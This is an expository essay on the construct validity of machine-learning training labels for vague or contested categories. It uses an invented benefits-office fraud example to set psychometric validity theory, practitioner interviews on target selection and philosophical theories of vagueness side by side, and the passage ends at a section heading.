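# Construct validity of training labels when the target category is contested or vague

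## From a category to a training label

Construct validity, a term from psychology and the social sciences, is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading a measure as a measure of the concept in its name. An intelligence test has construct validity to the extent that people have good grounds for treating its results as facts about intelligence. The concept also applies to machine-learning models that flag fraud, predict reoffending or filter harmful text. Such a model learns from past cases, each with a training label, which is a recorded value (often yes or no) that the model learns to reproduce. The target category is what the model's users understand it to detect, such as fraud. Someone had to decide which past cases to label "fraud". That decision hardly matters when people agree on what the category means and can check each case. But if the category is vague or its definition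 is disputed, two careful teams can label the same cases differently and end up with models that flag different people.

### Learning from labelled cases

Developers usually build these models with supervised learning. They collect past cases, each with features, which are the facts available at the time of prediction, and a label, which is the recorded answer. An algorithm searches for a rule that connects the features to the labels, and the developers then apply that rule to new cases. The unknown answer in a new case may concern the future or something that has already happened. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the examples of a lender who wonders whether an applicant will repay and an analyst who wonders whether a fraud has already happened.

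For each new case the model produces a score, usually a number between 0 and 1. If X stands for the features and Y for the label, with Y = 1 meaning "yes", the ideal score for a case with features x is P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of cases with exactly those features that are labelled "yes". Real models only approximate this score, because no dataset has enough cases for every combination of features. An organisation that uses the scores to make decisions picks a threshold and treats every case above it as a "yes". If a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, the best threshold for the ideal score is one half. If false alarms are worse, it should be higher.

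A model could do well on its training cases by memorising them, so developers test it on cases they have held back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division into training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. In the test results, a false positive is a case labelled "no" that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all "no" cases that it flags. A false negative is a case labelled "yes" that it misses. Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, can mislead when the category is rare. A model that predicts "no fatal traffic accident" for every person will nearly always be correct, but it is useless because it misses every "yes" case.

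Two other common measures are AUC and calibration. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration depends on the actual values of the scores. A model is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r at every score r, so that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 carry the label. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if 5% of all cases carry the label and the model gives every case a score of 0.05, it is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the cases. *Classification* warns that calibration describes the whole group of people who share a score, so it does not settle anything about one person.

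In all these formulas, Y is the recorded label. The held-out cases normally get their labels the same way as the training cases, so a good test result is evidence that the model reproduces the labels but not that the labels match the category.

### Seven links, and a choice at each

An invented benefits office will serve as the running example. Claimants must report changes in their income by a deadline, and some of them report late. The office wants a model that predicts "fraud" among these claims, so that its investigators know which files to open first. Its staff have three candidate definitions:

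- *Any overpayment*: because the claimant reported income late, the office paid out more than the claimant was entitled to.
- *Overpayment after a warning*: the office overpaid, and it had already warned this claimant about the duty to report.
- *Proven intent*: the office overpaid, and an investigation proved that the claimant held back the information on purpose.

Both a claimant who misread a form and one who lied without leaving evidence of the lie can count as fraud cases under *any overpayment* but not under *proven intent*.

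The chain from the category to a decision about a claimant has seven links: category, definition, recording procedure, label, model, score, and decision. Somebody first chooses which category matters. The office asked about fraud, but it could have asked which claimants need help with the reporting form.

The next step is the label definition, the rule for assigning labels to cases. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought social scientists' vocabulary for this step to computer science. A construct is a concept, such as intent or socioeconomic status, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Operationalization turns a construct into something people can record or count. Jacobs and Wallach argue that developers habitually conflate the two, and that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair algorithms come from mismatches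 between them. The operationalization is often a proxy label, which records something related to the target category rather than the category itself. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of using past salary as a proxy for "employee quality". A model trained on that label would treat existing gender and racial pay gaps as differences in quality.

A written definition still needs a recording procedure, and mundane details of that procedure can decide cases. Jacobs and Wallach retell a finding by Human Rights Watch about Universal Credit, a British benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and would lose benefit as a result. If a model had learned from "overpayments" computed this way, some of its fraud cases would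 have been products of when people were paid. The invented office must likewise decide whether a warning counts from the day it is posted or only if the claimant opened it, and how long investigators keep looking for proof of intent before they close a file.

The office then has to fit each case to one of the label's values. Some investigations will still be open when the developer extracts the data, and a yes-or-no label has no value for them. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) gives the example of an old benchmark dataset whose compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility into the "poisonous" class and kept no record of which ones they were. Treating them as poisonous is sensible for a forager, but it contaminates the data for a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes toxic species, and nobody can now remove the uncertain cases.

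Technical work focuses mostly on the choice of features and algorithm, but errors in the label affect a model differently from errors in a feature. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, argues that a biased definition of the outcome is "guaranteed to bias the predictions" relative to the construct, which is not necessarily true of other attributes. A model may learn to give a poor feature little weight, but it can't discount a poor label in the same way, because training fits its predictions to the label.

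The office also has to name the score on the caseworker's screen. The same model output could appear as "probability of fraud: 0.7" or "probability that we will find an overpayment: 0.7", and a caseworker would probably treat the claimant differently depending on the name. Finally, the office chooses a threshold and an action. It might send a reminder, stop the payments or refer the file to a prosecutor, and a score high enough to justify a reminder may be far too low to justify a prosecution. The action can also affect which claimants later meet the definition. *Classification* points out that the standard set-up assumes predictions do not influence outcomes, an assumption that users of a model often violate. If the office adopts the definition *overpayment after a warning* and warns claimants with high scores, it helps to decide who can meet that definition next year.

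### How data scientists pick a target

The best recent evidence suggests that practitioners move from concept to data in a less orderly way than this chain implies. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, between September and December 2023. Each interview lasted about an hour. In the longer part, participants described a model they had built, including how the team had picked its outcome and how they knew it was the right one. They then did a hypothetical task. Healthcare participants chose an outcome for predicting high "medical acuity" in an emergency department, from options that included hospital admission, death in hospital and a twelve-hour stay. Education participants chose an outcome for predicting which students were "academically at risk". The interviewers then showed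 how well a model could predict each outcome and asked participants to reconsider their choice.

"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand, and it fits the participants' accounts well. They mostly started from data collected for another purpose, tried an outcome, looked at the results and tried again. They wanted a target that was valid, but also predictable, simple and usable in other places, and that required few resources to obtain. They compromised most readily on validity. One participant would not proceed with a project unless the AUC reached 0.7. Nobody reported a comparable cut-off for validity, and Guerdan and colleagues think this is because validity, unlike predictive performance, can't be reduced to a single number.

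Some participants replaced the outcome with a different one, which Guerdan and colleagues call swapping. A researcher who wanted to predict "health complications" of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely tied to the biomarkers already in the data. The new target was more predictable partly because the features and the outcome overlapped. The researcher accepted this because the project was a demonstration of a method, but would have worried more about a model for clinical use. In the benefits office, a developer who found *proven intent* too rare to predict could quickly swap to *any overpayment*. The AUC might well improve, and the tool could still label its predictions "fraud".

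Other changes were smaller. A data scientist working on animal health found that vets could recognise diabetes in a dog but could not state rules for finding it in a database. They went through the records together, looked for animals the current rules had misclassified, and added or changed a rule each time, such as one about white blood cell counts. They did this 20 to 30 times. The data scientist was eventually willing to accept 10% of diseases being mislabelled, provided the definition covered the main dimensions of the disease.

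Guerdan and colleagues call this search for misclassified cases "poking holes" in a label definition. A director at an essay-scoring company did it by printing out student essays and asking colleagues who had been teachers why someone had given each essay its label. The practice is useful because it catches errors that no accuracy figure would reveal, but it requires someone who knows the right answer on sight. A vet may be able to settle whether a dog has diabetes, but three experienced caseworkers may give different answers about a claimant who reported two months late after one ambiguous letter, each with a decent reason.

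One participant developed a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease. It predicted test results accurately, but the participant noticed that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone. No workaround seemed feasible, so the participant abandoned the project.

The study's fifteen interviews show that data scientists sometimes swap targets for more predictable ones and loosen their standards of validity as a project goes on, which Guerdan and colleagues call standard erosion. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, or how far the resulting labels were from the concepts they stood for. The interviewers recruited through their own professional networks, heard only the data scientists' side, and recruited no one for their work on fraud or criminal justice.

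### Constructed, and still better or worse

Developers commonly call their reference labels "ground truth", a phrase borrowed from remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken on the ground to check an image taken from above. Some researchers in the social study of science object to what the phrase implies. Jaton (2024), in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, draws on thirty months embedded with AI teams and concludes that these datasets are deliberately constructed. Högberg and colleagues extend the claim to all ground truths. Someone decides what to observe, which instrument to use, which classes exist, and who assigns cases to them. A different choice on any of these points would have produced different labels for the same task.

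Even physical measurement fits the pattern. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers then merged the types into 5 and trained again, and accuracy rose to 92%. Högberg and colleagues argue that the right set of labels depends on what the planners of a rover landing need to tell apart. They answer the objection that expert labellers simply record the facts by citing medical experts, who disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. They also think more data would not help, since somebody would have constructed that data too.

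The argument seems correct, but some of its wording goes further than the argument supports. Jaton moves from "deliberately constructed" to "limited and arbitrary", but something can be deliberately constructed without being arbitrary. Jacobs and Wallach show why with human height. Measuring it requires deciding whether hair and shoes count, and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. Once those decisions are made, a ruler gives readings of the form *ĥ* = *h* + *ε*, the person's height plus an error, and if the errors average zero, the mean of many readings converges on *h*. Self-reported heights on dating sites also come from a procedure that people devised, but they are plainly a worse measure than the ruler's readings. Their errors do not average out, because both men and women exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more.

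Högberg and colleagues would not disagree. They want developers to acknowledge the construction because doing so makes a ground truth "better, sharper, more useful", if also narrower in its application. But since the thesis holds for every dataset, it is no help in telling good labels from bad ones. That requires comparing a particular label with the category it stands for. *Introduction* gives an example from the criminal courts. A court can record directly whether a defendant turned up for trial, but nobody can record directly who committed a crime, so developers use arrests. The benefits office's possible labels differ in a similar way. It can read *any overpayment* off its own ledger with few disputes, but the label includes honest mistakes. *Proven intent* is closer to what most people mean by fraud, but it depends on how hard the investigators looked. To decide which is the better measure,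 and for what use, the office would need the tests of validity that psychologists began to develop for their own unobservable concepts.

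## Construct validity in psychology and social science

Psychologists once commonly validated a test by correlating its results with an outcome they already trusted, called the criterion. An employer who uses a block-sorting test to pick factory workers can compare the results with the workers' later output, without needing to know what the test measures. This doesn't work for a quality like anxiety, because no single outcome is good enough to serve as the criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out how to validate tests of such qualities. The idea of construct validity came from an American Psychological Association committee on which Cronbach and Meehl both served.

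The benefits office has the same problem with fraud, because any outcome it might use as the standard, such as an investigator's finding, is one of the labels whose validity is in doubt.

### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl describe a case in which the criterion may be no better than the test. A psychologist wants to know whether counting the dots in a drawing test is a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated the patient rigid, partly for straightening a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the disagreement does not show that the test is wrong. Similarly, when a fraud model disagrees with investigators' findings, either could be mistaken.

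Cronbach and Meehl's alternative is to look at many relations at once. Suppose a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In later studies, it correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two, only anxiety would explain this pattern. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observable things a nomological network. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve observations.

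For the benefits office, a small network around fraud might contain two expectations. Claimants who hid income on purpose should more often have other undeclared income. A clearer form should greatly reduce honest mistakes but have little effect on deliberate concealment. The office could test the second expectation by sending a redesigned form to a randomly chosen half of its claimants.

Suppose the new form halves the number of cases labelled "fraud". Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction. The label may not measure intent. The theory may be wrong, since a clearer form might also deter liars by showing them what the office checks. Or the trial may have been flawed, if investigators happened to open fewer files in the group with the new form. The failed prediction alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If the office changes its theory to fit the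 result, it needs fresh data to test the new version. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to gamble on any of the three, but when a test is used to make decisions, they put the burden of proof on the test.

All of this assumes that people agree on the network. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who study "aggressiveness". One means open assault on others, and the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. They conclude that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network. If one manager in the benefits office thinks fraud requires a deliberate lie and another includes reckless disregard of the rules, no set of correlations will satisfy both.

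A vague starting point is less of a problem. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to accept thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch, were consistent across observers, and revealed regularities that people had missed by touch, such as stable melting points. Thermometers then replaced touch as the standard for judging temperature. Fraud labels could improve in the same way, but only if there are comparable regularities to find.

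Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put bounds on a measure's validity. The square of the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the definition of creativity excludes. Then at least .40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory puzzle that does call for creativity, about .60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variance. Few psychologists have estimated such bounds. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that, as a result, nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

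### Agreement between different methods

Two investigators who read the same file may both conclude that the claimant lied because of the claimant's intent or because of how a colleague put the file together. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, used this kind of ambiguity to separate reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity shows in agreement between methods as different as possible. Since methods can be more or less independent, they treat reliability and validity as regions on a continuum.

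Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant evidence: a measure should not correlate too highly with measures of other things. In an early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated .63. The traits themselves are unlikely to be so closely related, so the raters' general impressions of each teacher probably influenced both scores. To separate the effects of trait and method, researchers need to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

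The benefits office could do this with a sample of late-reported claims. An investigator reads each file and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for signs of deliberate concealment ("fraud") and one for signs of honest error, such as a misread form. A panel that does not know the investigator's conclusions also scores each claim on both scales, using its own interview with the claimant. A claim can show signs of both or of neither, but the office expects the two scores to have a mildly negative correlation. The table gives invented results for two such offices.

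| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (file), scored twice by the same investigator | trait and method | .85 | .85 |
| Fraud (file) and fraud (panel) | trait | .60 | .15 |
| Honest error (file) and honest error (panel) | trait | .55 | .10 |
| Fraud (file) and honest error (file) | method | −.20 | .65 |
| Fraud (panel) and honest error (panel) | method | −.25 | −.25 |
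| Fraud (file) and honest error (panel) | neither | −.15 | .20 |
| Honest error (file) and fraud (panel) | neither | −.20 | .10 |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate substantially. Those correlations should be higher than correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, and higher than those between scores that share only a method. The traits should also show the same pattern of correlations with each other whichever method the office uses. Office A meets all four criteria, which supports its fraud label.

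Office B fails on all four. Its investigators' fraud scores correlate weakly with the panel's fraud scores (.15) and strongly with the same investigators' honest-error scores (.65). The scores probably depend on the thickness of the file, because investigators who dug for longer found more signs of both fraud and honest error. A model trained on this label would learn to predict which claims get long investigations. The first row doesn't reveal the problem, because the investigators in both offices are equally consistent.

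Real data often looked more like office B. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated between .23 and .31 with one another, and between .31 and .48 with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

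Office A's result shows that the investigators and the panel detect something in common, and that it isn't honest error, but it could still be a shared prejudice, for instance against claimants who speak hesitantly. The office could test for that by having both groups score hesitant speech as a third trait.

### One concept of validity, and an argument for each use

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is one overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support both the interpretation of scores and the actions people take on them. Testing specialists had come to treat content, criterion and construct validity as separate types, any one of which could justify a test, a view Messick calls "fragmented and incomplete". In Messick's account, evidence about a test's content or its correlation with a criterion contributes to the overall judgement. Messick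 uses "score" for any coding or summary of consistent behaviour, so the theory applies to a fraud label as well as an exam mark.

Messick names two main threats. One is construct underrepresentation, where a measure leaves out part of the concept. *Proven intent* has this fault as a label for fraud, because it misses everyone who lied without leaving evidence. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also reflect something outside the concept. *Any overpayment* has this fault, because it includes people who misread the form. Both threats are present in every assessment, according to Messick, and reducing one can increase the other. If the office loosens its standard of proof to catch more liars, it will probably also mislabel more claimants who were only confused.

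Messick also counts the consequences of a measure as part of the evidence on its validity, but harms count against validity only if they come from a defect in the measure. Suppose prosecutions for benefit fraud leave some claimants homeless. If those claimants had only misread the form, the harm comes from a defect in the label, and anyone validating the label has to investigate it. If they did lie, the label may be valid, and the harm raises a question of social policy about how to punish fraud. Messick treats the name of a construct as something to examine too, since names such as "fraud" carry value judgements.

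The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this broad idea into a procedure, which *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) summarises. Researchers first state the interpretation they propose and list the assumptions needed to get from the scores to that interpretation. They then collect the relevant evidence, examining the weakest assumptions most closely. Finally, they adjust the argument or the interpretation. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a set of professional guidelines, takes an approach close to Kane's and Messick's.

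Under this procedure, the same label can be good enough for one use but not for another. If the office wants to send reminder letters, it needs to show that *any overpayment* identifies claimants who are likely to report late again. Intent doesn't matter, since a reminder is useful to a confused claimant too. If it wants to refer claimants to a prosecutor, it has to assume that an overpayment shows intent to deceive, which is false for everyone who made an honest mistake.

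The main weakness of the approach is that people may leave out assumptions. To illustrate the approach, Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick points out that none of them concerned how the test adds up marks. With a single total, strength in some algebra skills can make up for weakness in others, even if calculus requires all of them. Anglin thinks an argument-based approach may be better in theory, but prefers a checklist of known threats as more practical for researchers who use machine learning.

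### From background concept to score

Political scientists have had to measure concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) divide this work into four levels. The background concept is the range of meanings people attach to a word. A researcher turns this into a systematized concept, usually an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for classifying cases, and scores are the results. Adcock and Collier restrict validity to the last three levels, where the question is whether the scores capture the systematized concept. They treat whether that concept was a good choice as a separate debate.

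Their example is an indicator that gives Mexico, before its change of ruling party in 2000, a 5 out of 10 for democracy. One critic might think the indicator measures free elections poorly, which is an objection to the measurement. Another might think democracy involves more than free elections, which is an objection to the concept. If they don't separate these objections, they can agree on every fact about Mexico and still not settle the score.

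The background concept still limits the choice of definition, and a researcher who strays too far from it will be misunderstood. Scoring cases can also lead researchers to improve a definition. For example, some Latin American countries held free elections while their armies kept control of important areas of policy, and they counted as democracies under definitions based on elections alone. Many scholars responded by adding a requirement that the elected government have the power to govern.

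In the benefits office, the systematized concept might be "withholding information on purpose to receive money", with an investigator's finding as the indicator. An office that goes straight from the word "fraud" to the overpayments in its ledger skips the systematized concept and cannot say what its label is supposed to capture. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, think developers often do the same when they measure unfairness in systems that generate text and images.

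Adcock and Collier's division works well among researchers who read each other's definitions. It works less well in a benefits office, where a caseworker sees the word "fraud" but probably never reads the definition. A label can measure the office's systematized concept very well and still mislead anyone who takes the word in its ordinary sense.

### Jacobs and Wallach's checks, applied to a label

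Jacobs and Wallach assembled these traditions into a set of checks for computational systems. The first is test–retest reliability, which means that repeated measurements should give similar results if the construct has not changed. They mention Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Few people would believe that his teaching had changed so much. The office can run a similar check by having investigators relabel old files without showing them the earlier conclusions.

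Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between different raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. That omission seems a mistake for labels that people assign by hand. Anglin recommends reporting how often labellers agree and what instructions they followed. The instructions for one project on teachers' questions ran to 74 pages and covered how to label ambiguous questions like "What else?"

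They then divide validity into seven aspects. Applied to the office's fraud label, they come to this:

- *Face validity*: do the labels look plausible? If the fraud cases include people who were in hospital on the reporting deadline, something is wrong. Passing this check proves little, but a label that fails it is unlikely to pass the others.
- *Content validity*: does the label cover the whole concept and nothing else? This includes saying which meaning of a disputed concept the office has chosen. *Any overpayment*, for example, leaves out attempted frauds that the office caught before paying.
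- *Convergent validity*: does the label agree with other measures of fraud that have already been through validation? The blind panel could provide one, if the office had validated the panel's judgements.
- *Discriminant validity*: does the label also pick up other constructs? If it follows claimants' reading ability much more closely than anyone would expect lying to, it is probably recording confusion.
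- *Predictive validity*: does the label predict related facts that played no part in assigning it? Claimants labelled "fraud" should have undeclared bank accounts more often than others. A held-out test does not check this.
- *Hypothesis validity*: does the label support interesting hypotheses about fraud, for instance that people lie less when they expect checks? Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between this and predictive validity is blurred.
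- *Consequential validity*: what happens when people use the label? If managers reward investigators for fraud findings, investigators may start to stretch the definition. Jacobs and Wallach say that people should not use measurements in contexts where the consequences would compromise values they want to uphold.

Jacobs and Wallach credit consequential validity to Messick, who had warned against treating it as a separate type of validity. The difference can matter when a measure has bad consequences. Messick would first ask whether a fault in the measure caused them, while Jacobs and Wallach's rule against using the measurements applies either way.

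Convergent validity is the easiest of the seven to misuse. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with other poorly validated measures gives "a false sense of security". Scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, would probably correlate with scores from other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and the agreement would conceal their shared weakness. The benefits office might find that 80% of its fraud cases also appear on a housing agency's fraud list. If both agencies investigate mainly in response to neighbours' tips, the overlap may show only that the same neighbours reported people to both. The office would learn more from a smaller overlap with a list that another agency compiled by checking claims at random.

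### Whether the attribute has to exist

Some psychologists think this tradition is mistaken about what validity is. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury, regardless of what anyone believes about either. In another paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate the question of what validity means from three questions that Messick's unified concept combines with it: how people can know that a test is valid, how they should investigate its validity, and when they should use the scores.

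*The End of Construct Validity*, a later paper by Borsboom and other colleagues, argues that the older theory has absurd results. People once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and they had measures of it. If validity depends on the evidence for an interpretation, then interpreting those measures as measures of phlogiston was valid until scientists refuted the theory. Borsboom and colleagues would say that the measures were never valid, because phlogiston never existed.

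The causal condition rules out some bad labels that can pass a test of correlation. Suppose the office labels every late report from one district as fraud, and lying is common there. The label correlates with lying, but a claimant's lie doesn't affect where the claimant lives, so on Borsboom's account the label does not measure lying. The condition is less useful for choosing between the office's own definitions. Intent to deceive causes some of the cases under both *any overpayment* and *proven intent*, so both definitions seem to meet the condition, taken literally. The office would still need Messick's two threats to describe how each definition goes wrong.

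The objection is most serious when people don't agree on what a category refers to. People who call a text "harmful" may mean that it upsets its target, that it encourages violence, or that it breaks a website's rules. If the word does not refer to one attribute, the first condition fails, and no label can be a valid measure of harmfulness, however consistently people apply it. The same problem arises with "fraud" in an office where some people mean lying and others include carelessness. A label for a narrower category, such as "breaks rule 4", might still be valid.

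Defenders of the broader view have several replies. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes the validity of a measure, relative to a construct, from the legitimacy of the construct itself, so a label could accurately measure an office's definition even if the definition were poor. Messick holds that validation applies to any interpretation of scores, including those that involve no theoretical construct. He also calls validity "an evolving property", so on his view we should expect the verdict to change when the evidence does. Someone who follows Kane can reply that the evidence only has to support what the user claims. If the office says "a trained caseworker would probably refer this claim", it needs evidence about caseworkers, not proof that a hidden attribute called fraud exists.

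Some categories also consist of the things people record. Borsboom (2006) distinguishes reflective models, in which a construct causes the observations, from formative models, in which the observations determine the construct. *Overpayment after a warning* is formative, because an overpayment and an earlier warning are enough to put a case in the category, with no further fact to detect. Borsboom criticizes researchers who build a composite this way and then treat it as a cause. Personality psychologists, for example, have extracted five components from test results and described them as biologically based tendencies, which the statistical method alone cannot justify. The office would make the same mistake if it used *overpayment after a warning* as its label and told caseworkers that a claimant with a high score was inclined to commit fraud.

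For most decisions about labels, both sides advise claiming only what the label can support and naming the label accordingly. Messick and Kane's approach seems more useful to an office that has to act before anyone has settled what fraud is. But it makes validity depend on whether an argument is convincing, and two groups with different concepts of fraud can each find their own argument convincing. Borsboom's account avoids that result only if there is an attribute for the label to measure.

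## Hidden, vague and contested categories

People can be unsure which label is right for different reasons, and it helps to know the reason before asking what the label measures. Four files at the benefits office show this. One claimant deliberately hid a second job and told nobody. Another reported new income 40 days late, and the staff can't say whether 40 days is "seriously late". A third left the office's letters unopened for months. Everyone agrees on the facts of that case, but one manager calls it fraud and another carelessness. The fourth reported on time after a reminder, and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

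It is easy to file all of these under "uncertain labels", but they call for different remedies.

| Reason for doubt | What the "true label" would be | Would more data settle it? | Would better labellers? | Would a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact (a secret job, an unreported burglary) | What actually happened | Yes, if evidence survives | Yes, if they can find the evidence | No |
| Vague category ("seriously late") | Depends on the theory of vagueness, unless someone sets a cut-off | No | No | Yes, by setting a cut-off |
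| Contested category (unopened letters as "fraud") | Whatever follows from one side's definition | Rarely | Only once they have a definition to apply | It settles the record but not the dispute |
| Prevented outcome (a reminded claimant) | What would have happened without the reminder | For groups, but not for individuals | No | No |

The office can always fill an empty database field by deciding what to enter, but in the cases of the secret job and the reminded claimant, it would only be recording a guess.

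A labeller may mark a case "unclear" because a fact is hidden or because the category is vague, and may not be able to tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother can't tell by looking whether he is obese. She could calculate his body mass index, consult a weight-for-height chart, and consider his muscle and bones. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the question, in which case the problem probably lies in the concept of obesity rather than in the tests. People sometimes decide too early that a question can't be settled. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins may sound unanswerable. Detectives once had no way to tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints.

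Prevented outcomes are harder to classify as hidden, vague or contested. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, mentions a puzzle about Charles, who died without ever facing danger. Some philosophers think there is no right answer to whether Charles was brave, because no evidence could bear on it. The same doubt applies to whether the reminded claimant would have reported late without the reminder, even though "reported after the deadline" is precise. The office could send reminders to a randomly chosen half of its claimants. If 30% of the others report late and only 10% of the reminded ones do, reminders reduce late reports by about 20 per 100 claimants. The office still wouldn't know which of the reminded claimants would otherwise have been late.

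### How late is seriously late?

The category "late" is sharp, because it covers any report that arrives after the deadline, but "seriously late" is vague. A report 365 days late clearly qualifies. One day doesn't seem to separate serious from minor lateness, so if a report *n* days late qualifies, a report *n* − 1 days late should too. Applying this rule 364 times makes a report one day late seriously late, which is absurd. By the same reasoning, if a £5,000 overpayment is "substantial" and a penny never makes the difference, an overpayment of one penny is substantial. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, and the classic example is how many grains of sand make a heap.

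In standard logic, rejecting the rule means accepting that, for some number *n*, a report *n* days late is seriously late and a report *n* − 1 days late is not. Most people find it hard to believe that their words have boundaries that sharp.

Adding a label doesn't remove the difficulty. Dworkin points out that "Is Tom young or old?" may have no right answer because it leaves out middle age, and another label would fix that. "Is Tom middle-aged or not?" leaves nothing out, yet it may still have no right answer if Tom is at the border. Similarly, if the office adds the label "borderline", no particular day will seem to be the first borderline one.

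### Three theories of a borderline case

Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory among the most popular responses to the paradox. To compare them, suppose everyone agrees that 30 days is not seriously late and that 60 days is. The cut-off, meaning the smallest number of days that counts, could then be any of the 30 values from 31 to 60. (This is a simplification, since the ends of that range would be vague too.)

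Epistemicists think there is a true cut-off that nobody knows. According to Timothy Williamson, it depends on how a great many speakers use the words, in a way as unpredictable as the weather months ahead. On this view the 40-day report has a true label. If all 30 cut-offs are equally likely, ten of them (31 to 40) make the report seriously late, so the probability that the true label is "yes" is one third. A labeller could record that probability, but one who has to choose "yes" or "no" may make an error that nobody will ever discover.

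Supervaluationists deny that there is one hidden cut-off. They consider every precisification, which is a way of drawing a sharp boundary that keeps the clear cases right. A statement is true if it holds under all of them and false if it fails under all of them. "A 40-day report is seriously late" holds under ten cut-offs and fails under twenty, so it is neither true nor false, and the most accurate label is a blank. But some statements about borderline cases are true, such as "if a 40-day report is seriously late, so is a 45-day report", which holds under every cut-off. An office can therefore look for inconsistent pairs of labels even where it can't check any single label. Critics object that supervaluationists must count "there is a first seriously late day" as true, because it also holds under every cut-off, yet they deny that any such day really exists.

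Degree theorists say that statements can be partly true. They might give "a 40-day report is seriously late" a truth value of one third, which looks like the epistemicist's probability but combines differently with other values. Suppose the office defines a serious case as one that is both seriously late and substantially overpaid, and "substantially overpaid" has a value of one half. In the usual version of the theory, a statement joined by "and" is only as true as its least true part, so the value is one third. If the numbers were independent probabilities, the office would multiply them and get one sixth. A developer who trains a model on fractional labels therefore needs to know whether the labellers meant degrees of truth or probabilities. Labellers may also find such precision artificial, because they would need a reason to write 0.33 rather than 0.34.

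None of these theories settles whether the office should label the 40-day file "yes" or "no". If it wants a yes-or-no label, it has to pick a cut-off, and the encyclopedia's criteria for a good way to make a vague term precise are simplicity, closeness to existing usage, and fruitfulness. If the office leaves the choice to its labellers, irrelevant factors are likely to influence them. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that people who work through a gradual series tend to stay with a category once they have switched to it, and she and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment. Someone who moves from blue to green and then goes back will call some shades green that they had called blue on the way out. Staff who read the files from least late to most late might therefore draw the line in a different place from staff who read them in the opposite order, and this alone could cause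 some disagreement between labellers.

### Essentially contested concepts

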